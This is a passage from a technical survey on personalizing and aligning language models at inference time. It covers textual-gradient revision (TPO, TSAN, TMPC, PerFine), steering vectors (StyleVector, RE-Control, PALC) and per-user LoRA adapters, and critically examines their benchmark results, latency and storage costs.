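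One of the paper's examples uses the question "How do you get water in the desert?" The lowest-scoring answer was a single sentence about digging a hole or collecting dew. The highest-scoring answer described five methods: wells, rainwater, natural springs, desalination and fog nets. In its explanation, the model praised the second answer for its detail and called the first oversimplified. It gave instructions to add real examples, discuss the limits of each method, give practical tips and cite sources.

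The new answer kept the five methods and gave examples of most of them, such as Bedouin wells and fog harvesting in the Atacama. It also included a new paragraph on saving water, but one of the tips was to use water-efficient appliances, which would not help someone lost in a desert. It cited no sources and added nothing new about limits, so the model followed only about half of its own instructions.

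In another example, about software for 2D animation, the instructions were to include prices. The new answer listed them, but the model had to produce them from its training, and a reward model that scores only the text can't check them.

### The analogy with gradient descent

Ordinary training changes the weights θ step by step:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the step size. Li and colleagues built TPO on TextGrad, a software framework that imitates this procedure in words. If M is the frozen model, x the question, v the chosen answer and v̂ the rejected one, then

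textual loss = M(P_loss(x, v, v̂)),
textual gradient = M(P_grad(textual loss)),
new answers = M(P_update(textual gradient)),

where each P is a prompt template. The "loss" is the explanation and the "gradient" is the list of instructions.

A real gradient is derived mathematically from the loss, and a small enough step against it reduces the loss. A textual gradient, by contrast, is the model's suggestion about what to change. It has no step size and isn't guaranteed to improve the answer, so the system has to score every new batch. The model also has to infer why one answer scored higher than another, because it has no information about how the reward model works.

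Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy with gradient descent on a related task, repeatedly rewriting the instructions for a whole set of questions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. When they gave the model wrong answers to learn from, accuracy did not fall significantly, although gradient descent on wrong answers should do harm. Merging the separate loss, gradient and update steps into one request was significantly worse in only one of six comparisons. They think the feedback mostly improves general features such as answer format. But some of their tests had only five runs per setting and could easily have missed a real difference.

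TPO's comparison of a good answer with a bad one seems to help. Li and colleagues ran a version in which the model saw and criticised only the best answer. From the second round on, TPO's answers scored higher than this version's, although the scores came from the reward model that guided the process. A stricter test would swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. If the answers improved just as much, the reward model's ranking would add nothing to the criticism.

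### Results on general benchmarks

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a model trained on example answers but not on preferences, with N = 5, D = 2 and a reward model called FsfairX. Li and colleagues compared it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has had extensive preference training, and with a model they trained from the SFT model using DPO on FsfairX's rankings. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests, and a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

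| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MATH-500 | HH-RLHF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 61.8 | −4.1 |
| SFT with TPO | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 71.2 | −0.6 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 63.4 | −2.8 |
| Instruct | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 66.4 | −0.5 |
| Instruct with TPO | 69.5 | 48.5 | 39.1 | 71.6 | 1.3 |

With TPO, the SFT model beat the DPO model on every benchmark and Instruct on most. FsfairX itself scored the answers on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety test, so those two results are circular.

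Much of the gain on AlpacaEval appears to have come from longer answers. Judge models tend to favour long answers, and the corrected score is meant to remove that effect. The SFT model's raw score was lower than its corrected score, which means its answers were short. After TPO, the raw score had risen by 24 points and was the higher of the two. The corrected score had risen by only 5, which left the model behind Instruct. The Arena-Hard scores are raw win rates, so part of the 26-point gain there is probably due to length as well.

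The 9-point gain on MATH-500 is harder to dismiss, because a wrong answer is marked wrong however long it is. But using a reward model to choose the best of 15 solutions could also raise accuracy without any criticism, and the paper doesn't report results for that method on these problems.

Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N on samples of 100 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 chose TPO's answer over the best of 30 samples in 65.2% of comparisons and over the best of 60 in 57.5%, although TPO generates only 15 answers. Even with 300 comparisons in total, the second figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and neither figure is corrected for answer length. Still, revision seems to improve quality more per generated answer than sampling alone does.

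### Seven stages in sequence

TPO generates N(D+1) answers, D explanations and D sets of instructions. At D = 2 and N = 5, that is 15 answers, two explanations and two sets of instructions. A graphics card can generate the five answers in a batch at the same time, but each explanation depends on the scores from the batch before it, each set of instructions depends on the explanation, and each new batch depends on the instructions. TPO therefore has 1 + 3D stages, or seven for D = 2, which must run in sequence even with more hardware.

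The model writes full answers in three of the seven stages, and each of these stages lasts until the longest answer in its batch is finished. The other four stages produce explanations and instructions, and are usually shorter. The user therefore waits at least three times as long as for an ordinary answer, and up to about seven times as long if the explanations and instructions are as long as the answers. Best-of-60 generates four times as many answers but needs only one stage, so with enough hardware it is much faster for the user. Like best-of-N, TPO can't stream its output.

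A developer can shorten the wait by running fewer rounds with more answers in each, though this takes more computation. In Li and colleagues' tests, two rounds with 15 answers each reached about the same reward as four rounds with five. The first option generates 45 answers in seven stages, while the second generates 25 answers in 13 stages. An "ultra" setting with five rounds of 20 answers raised the Arena-Hard score to 77.5 and put the length-corrected AlpacaEval score (37.8) just above Instruct's, but it takes 120 answers and 16 stages.

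Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, timed TPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that normally took 8 seconds to write a long answer. With three answers per batch, TPO took 90 seconds for two rounds and 148 for four. These times overstate the delay in a well-built service, because Wang and colleagues had removed the software that makes parallel generation efficient. The model calls probably ran one after another, since they count ten calls for two rounds, which at 8 seconds each would take 80 seconds in sequence, close to the 90 measured.

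Compared with generating an ordinary answer, TPO is one of the more computationally demanding methods available. Li and colleagues call it "lightweight" in the abstract of the conference version, which is true relative to training, since they estimate that about 7,800 queries take as much computation as training the DPO model did.

### When the model can't use criticism

TPO depends on the frozen model to write useful criticism and then act on it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, the average reward of each new batch fell from one round to the next, so the revisions were making the answers worse and the extra rounds were wasted. The answer that TPO returned still can't have scored lower than the best of the first batch.

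Whether this failure occurs depends on the task. Wang and colleagues used four rounds of TPO with the same 8-billion-parameter model to translate Chinese fiction, and scored the translations with an automatic quality measure. TPO raised the score from 84.4 to 88.8 for translations into English and from 86.3 to 92.6 for Russian, but lowered it from 89.0 to 87.7 for German.

Small models can benefit a lot from criticism that someone else has written. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Without feedback, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fixed 43% of the errors, and with simulated user feedback it fixed 78%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 86% to 96%. This suggests that small models struggle more with finding the fault than with correcting it. A larger model could write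 the criticism, but it could often write the answer itself instead.

Models don't always apply good criticism, however. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models, including Llama 4 and Claude 3.7, up to ten attempts at questions they had got wrong, with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to the correct answers. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off below what the models would have reached by using all the feedback. On competition mathematics, even the best of them ended 15 to 25 points short. In most of the remaining cases, the feedback was clear and correct, but the model didn't apply it. Current models are much better at mathematics and may also be better at using corrections.

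### Merging answers instead of revising one

In TPO, the model criticises one good answer and one bad one, so it ignores anything useful in the rest of the batch. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tries to use more of the batch with a method called TSAN. The model writes an analysis of the merits of the four highest-scoring answers, then a new answer that combines them. It then criticises the combined answer and writes four revisions, as in TPO. TSAN is named after the attention mechanism inside language models, which computes weighted sums of numbers, but it resembles that mechanism even less than TPO resembles gradient descent.

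Mo and colleagues tested both methods on a version of the SFT model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and on gpt-oss-20B, a newer model from OpenAI. Arena-Hard 2 is a harder version of Arena-Hard.

| Model and method | Arena-Hard 2 | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B SFT, 4-bit | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| with TPO, 5 rounds | 6.0 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 32.0 |
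| with TSAN, 5 rounds | 8.5 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 72.5 | 70.3 | 61.6 | 96.0 |
| with TPO, 5 rounds | 75.2 | 72.7 | 63.9 | 95.0 |
| with TSAN, 5 rounds | 82.8 | 75.9 | 67.9 | 97.6 |

On the older model, neither method was clearly better. The scores can't be compared with those in Li and colleagues' paper, where the SFT model solved 62% of the mathematics problems. It solved only 22% here, a much larger drop than 4-bit compression normally causes, so something else in the set-up must differ.

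The results for gpt-oss-20B are the closest thing to a replication of TPO on a newer model. Five rounds of TPO raised the judged scores by only 2 to 3 points and slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics. TSAN gained more, with 10 points on Arena-Hard 2. TPO also lowered the average reward on HH-RLHF from 1.63 to 1.44, which is hard to explain because the loop is supposed to return the answer that the same reward model scores highest.

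TSAN also tends to produce longer answers, because it combines the good points of four answers into one. When Mo and colleagues applied it to Qwen-3-Plus, a closed model, the raw AlpacaEval score rose from 68.4 to 71.7, but the length-corrected score fell from 65.1 to 57.6.

Mo and colleagues estimate that TSAN needs about 27% more computation per query than TPO. Waiting time increases by more than that because each round has five sequential stages instead of three. Over five rounds, TSAN runs 26 stages, compared with 16 for TPO.

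### Keeping the good passages

Wang and colleagues' own method, textual model predictive control (TMPC), does not use written criticism. In model predictive control, which engineers use to steer machines, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. TMPC cuts each answer into passages of about three sentences and scores each passage separately. It saves the passages that score above a threshold, then has the frozen model write complete new answers that build on them. Better passages from the new answers replace weaker saved ones.

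In the translation test, TMPC scored 94.6 for English, 91.5 for Russian and 91.7 for German. It beat TPO on two of the three languages and best-of-60 on all three. Best-of-60 did worse than a single ordinary translation into Russian and German, probably because it selected translations that the reward model had scored too highly. Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings from one automatic measure and evaluated the results with another, which avoids the usual circularity of using the same measure for both.

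TMPC also solved 61% of a set of short programming tasks, compared with 48% for TPO after four rounds. Both methods used the tasks' own tests as the reward, so the scores don't show how well the programs would do on tests that weren't used as the reward.

With a first draft and three rounds of three answers, TMPC generates ten answers in four stages. This took 108 seconds in Wang and colleagues' timings, longer than two rounds of TPO, but TMPC should be faster than TPO on hardware that can generate each batch in parallel. In translation into English, quality peaked after the third round and fell slightly with further rounds.

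TMPC would suit preferences about tone or vocabulary better than preferences about length. A reward model can score tone or vocabulary from three sentences, but whether an answer is short enough depends on the whole text. For the user who wants a brief explanation of mortgages, saving every good passage could make the answer too long.

### Making the criticism personal

None of TPO's benchmarks involves a particular user, and FsfairX scores answers by what people in general prefer. A personal reward model could replace FsfairX, but the model that writes the criticism would still be given only two labelled answers. If the user's reward model scored three sentences with a sum above five paragraphs without one, the explanation might attribute the difference to the brevity, the sum, or the lack of headings. A wrong guess would become an instruction that shapes every later answer, whereas a scoring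 error in best-of-N affects only a single choice. However, a reward model is more likely to rank the best and worst of five answers correctly than any other pair.

Information about the user, such as a stated preference or earlier texts, would help the critic. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes PerFine, a system that uses such information to write reviews in a user's style, without a reward model. The critic, a second language model, reads up to four of the user's past reviews, along with other people's reviews of the same item, and comments on the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and content. The first model revises the draft, and the critic keeps whichever version it judges to be more like the user's writing. The system repeats this five times.

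Maram and colleagues tested PerFine on 2,500 users from each of three websites, using an 8-billion-parameter model as the writer and a 14-billion-parameter model as the critic. A separate judge model scored from 0 to 1 how closely each result matched the user's real review.

| Reviews | First draft | Last revision | Better version kept each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.544 |
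| Goodreads | 0.534 | 0.565 | 0.585 |
| Amazon | 0.525 | 0.558 | 0.588 |

Keeping the better version accounted for about four fifths of the gain on Yelp and about two fifths to a half on the other two sites. Rewriting often made the text worse, and the comparison step rejected those rewrites. Measuring what the written comments add would require having the same critic choose among six independent drafts.

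The critic's ability mattered a lot. On Yelp, the score was 0.521 when the 8-billion-parameter model criticised its own drafts, 0.577 with a 32-billion-parameter critic and 0.590 with GPT-5 mini. Using a better model to write the answers helped at least as much as criticism did. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.581 on its first drafts, higher than the 8-billion-parameter model scored after five rounds with the 14-billion-parameter critic. Revision raised Ministral's score only to 0.600.

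PerFine processes about 29,000 tokens for each Yelp review and needs 16 stages in sequence. Maram and colleagues report an average of 3.7 seconds per review, but this measures throughput over a run of 2,500 reviews on one graphics card, so a single user would probably wait longer.

*PersonaAgent* (2025) avoids most of the wait by revising the user's stored instructions instead of each answer. The model compares its answers to past questions with what the user wrote or chose, criticises the instructions that produced them, and rewrites those instructions, so later answers need no further criticism. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, *Bridging Exploration and Persona* found that these answers beat ones written directly from the user's history 76% of the time. A method that chose among 400 ready-made personas, using ten comparisons by a simulated user for each question, reached 84%. However, the simulated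 user knew the target answer, so its choices gave that method information about each question that PersonaAgent didn't have.

The user can also write the criticism, as people already do when they reply "too long" to a chatbot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected such replies from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash's revisions addressed the problem in 89% of cases when it was given the user's comment and in 70% when it was not. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. This comparison favours revisions made with the comment, because a judge model scored all revisions on whether they addressed it. The judge also agreed only weakly with a human check on this material.

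When a strong judge model compared the two revisions directly, it often missed the improvement. Among the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also discarded about half of the comments, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because they wouldn't apply to other people with the same question. A judge that knows nothing about the user would probably do even worse on the discarded comments.

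## Adding a learned vector to the model's internal states or output scores

Steering methods generate the answer once, changing the model's internal states as it runs, whereas rewriting an answer takes several runs of the model in sequence.

In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the internal state for each token, also called the hidden state, is a list of 4,096 numbers that passes through 32 layers. The model then multiplies the final hidden state h by a fixed matrix W to get an output score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

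l = Wh.

The probability of token i is exp(l_i) divided by the sum of exp(l_j) over all tokens j, where l_i is the logit, or output score, of token i. Changing one logit makes that token more or less likely relative to all the others, while changing the hidden state affects many logits at once.

### Making a steering vector

To make a steering vector, the system runs the frozen model on texts in the user's style and on neutral texts about the same subjects. It averages the hidden states for each group and subtracts the neutral average from the user's. Ideally, the shared content cancels out and only the style is left. While writing a new answer, the system adds a multiple of this vector s to the hidden state:

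h′ = h + αs.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two of the user's texts give (1, 4) and (3, 2), which average (2, 3). The neutral versions give (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average (3, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (2, 3) − (3, 1) = (−1, 2).

The model is about to write the first word of the mortgage answer, and its state is (1.4, 1). In this example, the logit of "There" is the first number, the logit of "You" is the second, and the logit of "Behold" is half the second number minus 2.5 times the first.

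| α | State | "There" | "You" | "Behold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.4, 1) | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.5 | (0.9, 2) | 24% | 73% | 3% |
| 1 | (0.4, 3) | 6% | 86% | 7% |
| 2 | (−0.6, 5) | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | (−2.6, 9) | 0% | 12% | 88% |

A moderate α favours the direct opening this user likes, but a large α favours a word that happens to lie even further in the same direction. In practice, the system often adds the vector at a middle layer, and later layers transform it in ways that are harder to predict.

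### StyleVector: one vector per user

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces StyleVector, which makes a vector for each user. For every text in the user's history, GPT-3.5 generates a neutral text from the same prompt. The frozen model, Llama-2-7B-chat, processes both texts, and the system records the hidden state at the last token of each. It averages the differences between these pairs of states to get the user's vector, then adds that vector at one layer for every token the model generates.

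The researchers compared StyleVector with an adapter trained on each user's texts and with retrieved examples in the prompt. The scores are ROUGE-L, and the retrieval column shows the better of two retrievers.

| Task | No adaptation | Retrieval | Adapter | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
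| Headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Paper titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector scored about 9% higher on average than no adaptation, but half of that average comes from titles, where the result is hard to trust. The system took about 10 seconds to write a title or headline and 16 seconds to write an abstract, although real titles and headlines have about ten words and real abstracts have 144. So the model was probably adding a lot of text around its titles. If the vector removed some of that text, the ROUGE score would rise regardless of the author.

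A retest by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* supports this suspicion. They used a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 users, and also had GPT-5 rate how personal the texts were. OPPU trains an adapter for each user, and GLASS is their own steering method.

| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-L | Titles, ROUGE-L | GPT-5 rating, mean of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.131 | 0.388 | 1.11 |
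| Ordinary adapter | 0.143 | 0.408 | 1.79 |
| OPPU | 0.151 | 0.390 | 1.97 |
| StyleVector | 0.152 | 0.394 | 1.95 |
| GLASS | 0.164 | 0.430 | 2.09 |

StyleVector's gain on titles shrank from 26% to about 1.5%, while its gain on headlines grew from 3% to 16%. Overall, StyleVector performed as well as OPPU. The same test is not a sound basis for comparing steering with examples in the prompt, because the set-up looks faulty. Random examples cut the title score from 0.388 to 0.138, whereas Rezk and colleagues found that examples improved titles with models of 3 billion parameters or more.

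It is less clear how personal the vectors are. GPT-3.5 wrote all the neutral texts, so each vector includes the differences between human and chatbot writing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers that could tell a user's texts from the neutral ones using hidden states, but a classifier could do this just by recognising machine-written text. Grouping similar vectors gives better evidence that they are personal. Users in one group liked headlines that start with a number and end with a bracketed note, and users in another used dashes. A direct test would be to give each user someone else's vector, as Ma and colleagues did with fitted reward weights.

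A vector takes 0.01 megabytes of storage per user, compared with 17 for the adapter, so a million users would need about 10 gigabytes instead of 17 terabytes. Setting up the vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user, while the adapter took 62 to 132 seconds. The vector's set-up time probably excludes the time GPT-3.5 needs to write the neutral texts, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues count only two forward passes per past text.

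### RE-Control: a search at every token

StyleVector adds the same vector whatever the user asks. RE-Control, introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), instead calculates a new adjustment for each token. It first trains a value function, a small network that predicts the finished answer's reward from the current hidden state. The training target at each token is the value function's own prediction one token later, except at the last token, where it is the reward model's score for the whole answer.

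During generation, the system starts with an adjustment u of zero and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest:

u ← u + η∇V(h + u),

where η is the step size. It then draws the token using the logits W(h + u).

In the two-number example, suppose V is highest at (0.4, 2.5) and its gradient points toward that peak, with a length equal to the remaining distance. With η = 0.5, the state moves from (1.4, 1) to (0.9, 1.75) and then to (0.65, 2.13), and the probability of "You" rises from 40% to 77%. The steps shrink as the state nears the peak, so the system hardly changes an answer that already has a high predicted reward.

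Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on the HH-RLHF conversations, using GPT-4 to compare each answer with the preferred one in the dataset. RE-Control's win rate was 11.7 points higher than a fixed vector's on Vicuna-7B and 9.7 points higher on Falcon-7B. It also got a higher average reward than fine-tuning with DPO (6.21 against 6.05), but this comparison is circular because RE-Control steers towards that reward.

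RE-Control is slow because of its repeated updates. The value network for Vicuna has 33.6 million parameters, and each update runs forwards and backwards through it. Thirty updates per token therefore take about as much computation as a pass through 2 billion parameters (30 × 2 × 33.6 million), nearly 30% of a pass through the frozen model. In practice, the test run took 1.4 times as long as ordinary generation (0.85 hours against 0.60). Falcon needed 200 updates per token, and its run took 2.9 times as long.

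Processing several answers together removes much of the delay. In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed RE-Control on 1,000 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Processing the prompts one at a time took 71.5 minutes with RE-Control and 51.1 with the unmodified model. In batches of ten, both took 10.6 minutes. Batching alone should reduce the extra 20 minutes to about 2, so differences in answer length may partly explain why the gap disappeared.

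### PALC: correcting the output scores

Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, replace the search with a small network that calculates the correction in one go. It compresses the final hidden state to 256 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the rest into one correction per vocabulary token:

m = W_up · ReLU(W_down · h), l′ = l + γm.

The network has 256 × (4,096 + 32,000) ≈ 9.2 million parameters. Training raises the log-probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, much as DPO does, but changes only the small network. The developer can adjust the strength γ afterwards without retraining.

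Lee and In, who propose PALC, argue that logits are safer to change than hidden states because each logit belongs to a single token, while hidden states mix many features. That argument applies to methods that act at middle layers, but much less to RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues apply at the last layer. There, the output matrix W turns the hidden state h into logits. Adding a vector u to h gives W(h + u) = Wh + Wu, so RE-Control also just adds a correction, Wu, to the logits. The practical difference is that PALC learns how to calculate its correction during training, while RE-Control searches for one at every token.

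Papernotes' summary of the *PALC* paper gives the time each method took to generate 128 tokens on an H100 graphics card. It also gives PALC's score against each method on HH-RLHF, with GPT-5 as the judge and ties counted as half. CAA and BiPO add fixed steering vectors.

| Method | Seconds | Slowdown | PALC's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.79 | 1 | 58.2% |
| PALC | 1.93 | 1.08 | – |
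| BiPO | 2.19 | 1.22 | 49.0% |
| RE-Control | 2.32 | 1.30 | 61.7% |
| CAA | 2.51 | 1.40 | 77.2% |
| GenARM | 5.67 | 3.17 | 44.3% |
| ARGS | 7.88 | 4.40 | 55.5% |

PALC is much faster than the reward-guided methods GenARM and ARGS, but its answers lost to GenARM's. They also lost to those of a model fine-tuned with DPO, scoring 41.2% against it. These results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

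Adding a fixed vector takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model itself performs billions of operations. The 22% and 40% slowdowns must therefore come mostly from the software that interrupts the model to make the change, and well-written code should nearly eliminate them. PALC also adds little computation, since it has only 0.13% as many parameters as the frozen model.

StyleVector and GLASS were developed for individual users and tested on their writing, while RE-Control and PALC were tested only on general preferences. A personal version of RE-Control or PALC would lose the storage advantage. At two bytes per parameter, PALC's network takes 18 megabytes, about as much as the adapter in the StyleVector comparison, and RE-Control's takes 67. RE-Control would also need a personal reward model and many scored answers. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance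 sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that one RE-Control experiment used 349,000 prompts to train the value function.

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) fits a correction to the model's output scores for one person, but for a much simpler task. The model labels social media posts as left, centre or right, and the correction brings its labels closer to one annotator's.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

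A vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors for general behaviours, each made from 250 examples, on 500 new inputs per dataset. The vectors raised the score of the intended answer on average, but lowered it for 29% to 43% of inputs. On the six datasets hardest to steer, they lowered it for about half of the inputs.

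Steering worked better when the differences between the paired examples pointed the same way. In the two-number example, the differences (−1, 3) and (−1, 1) are closely aligned. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes most failures to differences that vary in direction, not in size. For someone who writes terse work emails and rambling letters to friends, the differences could largely cancel out. A developer could check how closely each user's differences align before deciding whether to steer.

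GLASS addresses this by grouping a user's past prompts and making a local vector for each group, along with a global vector for the user's writing as a whole. *Fints* (2025) builds a vector for each request, but its average GPT-5 rating in the test by Chen and colleagues was 1.86, below StyleVector's 1.95. *FleetPilot* (2026) also adapts the direction to the question and keeps retrieved texts in the prompt as a second source of information.

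Vectors can capture the topics of a user's past texts along with the style. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues pass the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each entry tends to represent something more specific. Style features extracted this way were less affected by changes in the topics or lengths of the past texts.

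### Too much steering

Every method gives worse results at high strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that a large α disrupted generation. Increasing RE-Control's step size first raised the reward and then lowered it, and over-steering brought measures of coherence and diversity close to zero. PALC's score against the unmodified model stayed between 55% and 58% for γ from 0.5 to 3, but fell to 39% at γ = 10.

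A higher reward score can hide a loss in overall quality. When Dang and colleagues added a fixed vector to Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, the average reward rose from 0.14 to 0.91, but a judge model's rating of overall quality fell from 5.36 to 5.05 out of 10. The same thing happened on a second dataset and with a second model. RE-Control raised both scores in all four cases, though quality rose by less than 0.2 points in three of them.

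However, results for fixed vectors vary widely, and evidently depend a lot on how the developer makes the vector. BiPO's results were about level with PALC's, and *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) reports that vectors made from as few as a hundred preference pairs never did worse than DPO.

There is less evidence on factual accuracy. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) warns that stronger steering can distort content as well as reduce fluency. The judge models' ratings combine accuracy with helpfulness and other qualities, so they can't show whether steered answers contain more false statements.

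### Adding vectors together

Preferences can be combined by adding their vectors, but this works well only if the vectors' directions don't conflict. Suppose the vector for brevity is (1, 0) and the one for worked sums is (−0.6, 0.8), because answers with sums tend to be longer. Their total is (0.4, 0.8), which moves the state only 0.4 units in each preferred direction, instead of the 1 unit each vector would give alone. Doubling the strength would raise both to 0.8, but would also bring the model closer to breaking down.

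*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* makes a separate vector for each aspect of an author's style, such as simple or complex wording, and then merges them. It makes each vector by comparing a text in the author's style with a paraphrase that reverses only that aspect, so the vector should not capture the topic.

GLASS adds its global and local vectors at different layers, and both helped. Removing the global vector lowered its ROUGE-L score for headlines from 0.164 to 0.138, and removing the local vector lowered it to 0.155. But both vectors describe the same person's style, so they are less likely to conflict than vectors for two separate preferences. Kong and colleagues trained RE-Control for only one reward at a time and left conflicting preferences to future work.

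## Training a small adapter for each user instead

A fixed steering vector moves every hidden state by the same amount. An adapter changes how the model computes those states, so its effect can depend on the question, but someone has to train it. The usual kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which PARM also builds on. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + sBA,

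where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and s is a scaling factor. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with rank 8 hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only A and B.

In the two-number example used above for steering vectors, suppose W leaves each state unchanged, A is the row (1, 0), B is the column (−1, 2) and s = 0.5. The adapter changes the state (1.4, 1), from which the model usually opens the mortgage answer with "There", to (0.7, 2.4), and the probability of "You" rises from 40% to 81%. It leaves the state (0, 3) unchanged because the first number is zero, whereas a steering vector would have moved both states.

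### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, introduced OPPU, the per-user adapter method that StyleVector roughly matched. It has two stages. The developer first trains a shared adapter on other people's data, so that the model learns the task, and merges it into the weights. The system then freezes the result and trains a separate adapter for each user by minimising

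−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

over the words y_t of that user's past texts. This teaches the model to imitate the user and needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model. For the mortgage question, a developer would instead have to train on answers the user chose, or on preference pairs with DPO.

Tan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and, for each task, the 100 users with the longest histories. These users averaged between 56 and 960 past items, depending on the task.

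| Task | Not personalised | Four retrieved examples | Adapter | Adapter and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

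Tan and colleagues say in their abstract that OPPU significantly outperforms prompt-based methods. This holds when the adapter is combined with examples in the prompt. The combination beat the same number of examples alone on all seven tasks they tested, though by only 0.001 on headlines. The adapter alone beat four retrieved examples on only two tasks, titles and ratings. An adapter therefore looks more like an addition to examples in the prompt than a replacement for them.

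Much of what training adds isn't specific to the user. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used ROUGE-L to compare an untrained Mistral-7B with the same model after shared training and after personal training.

| Task | Untrained | One shared adapter | OPPU | PLUME-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.116 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles | 0.317 | 0.414 | 0.451 | 0.454 |
| Abstracts | 0.169 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.232 |
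| Product reviews | 0.139 | 0.232 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Reddit posts | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.152 |

The shared adapter accounts for half to 86% of OPPU's gain over the untrained model. Comparing a per-user adapter with an untrained model therefore overstates the value of personal training. In the same test, retrieved examples barely improved on the untrained model (0.323 on titles), but the retrieval baseline seems to have had no training on the task, unlike the one in the OPPU experiments.

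PLUME uses this overlap to shrink the personal part. It keeps the shared matrices A and B and puts a small square matrix between them for each user, much as PARM does for preference weights. With a shared rank of 64, this takes 4,096 numbers per user for each adapted weight matrix. PLUME also adds a personal adapter of rank 4 to capture what the shared matrices miss. The smaller version, PLUME-s, also relies on the finding that a user's adapters are very similar across layers, so it uses one personal adapter for all layers, plus a rank-1 correction in each.

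OPPU at rank 64 needs 167.8 million parameters per user, PLUME 11.4 million and PLUME-s 3.7 million. By these counts, PLUME-s is 2.2% of OPPU's size, although the paper's own figure is 3.1%. PLUME and PLUME-s save storage but not training time, since the reported running times for all methods were 4.5 to 5 hours.

### Adapters without training for each user

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses one to produce a user's adapter in a single forward pass. A frozen text encoder turns a written profile of the user into a fixed-length list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes this list, along with codes for the layer and weight matrix being adapted, and outputs the entries of A and B. When the profile changes, the system runs the hypernetwork again instead of retraining.

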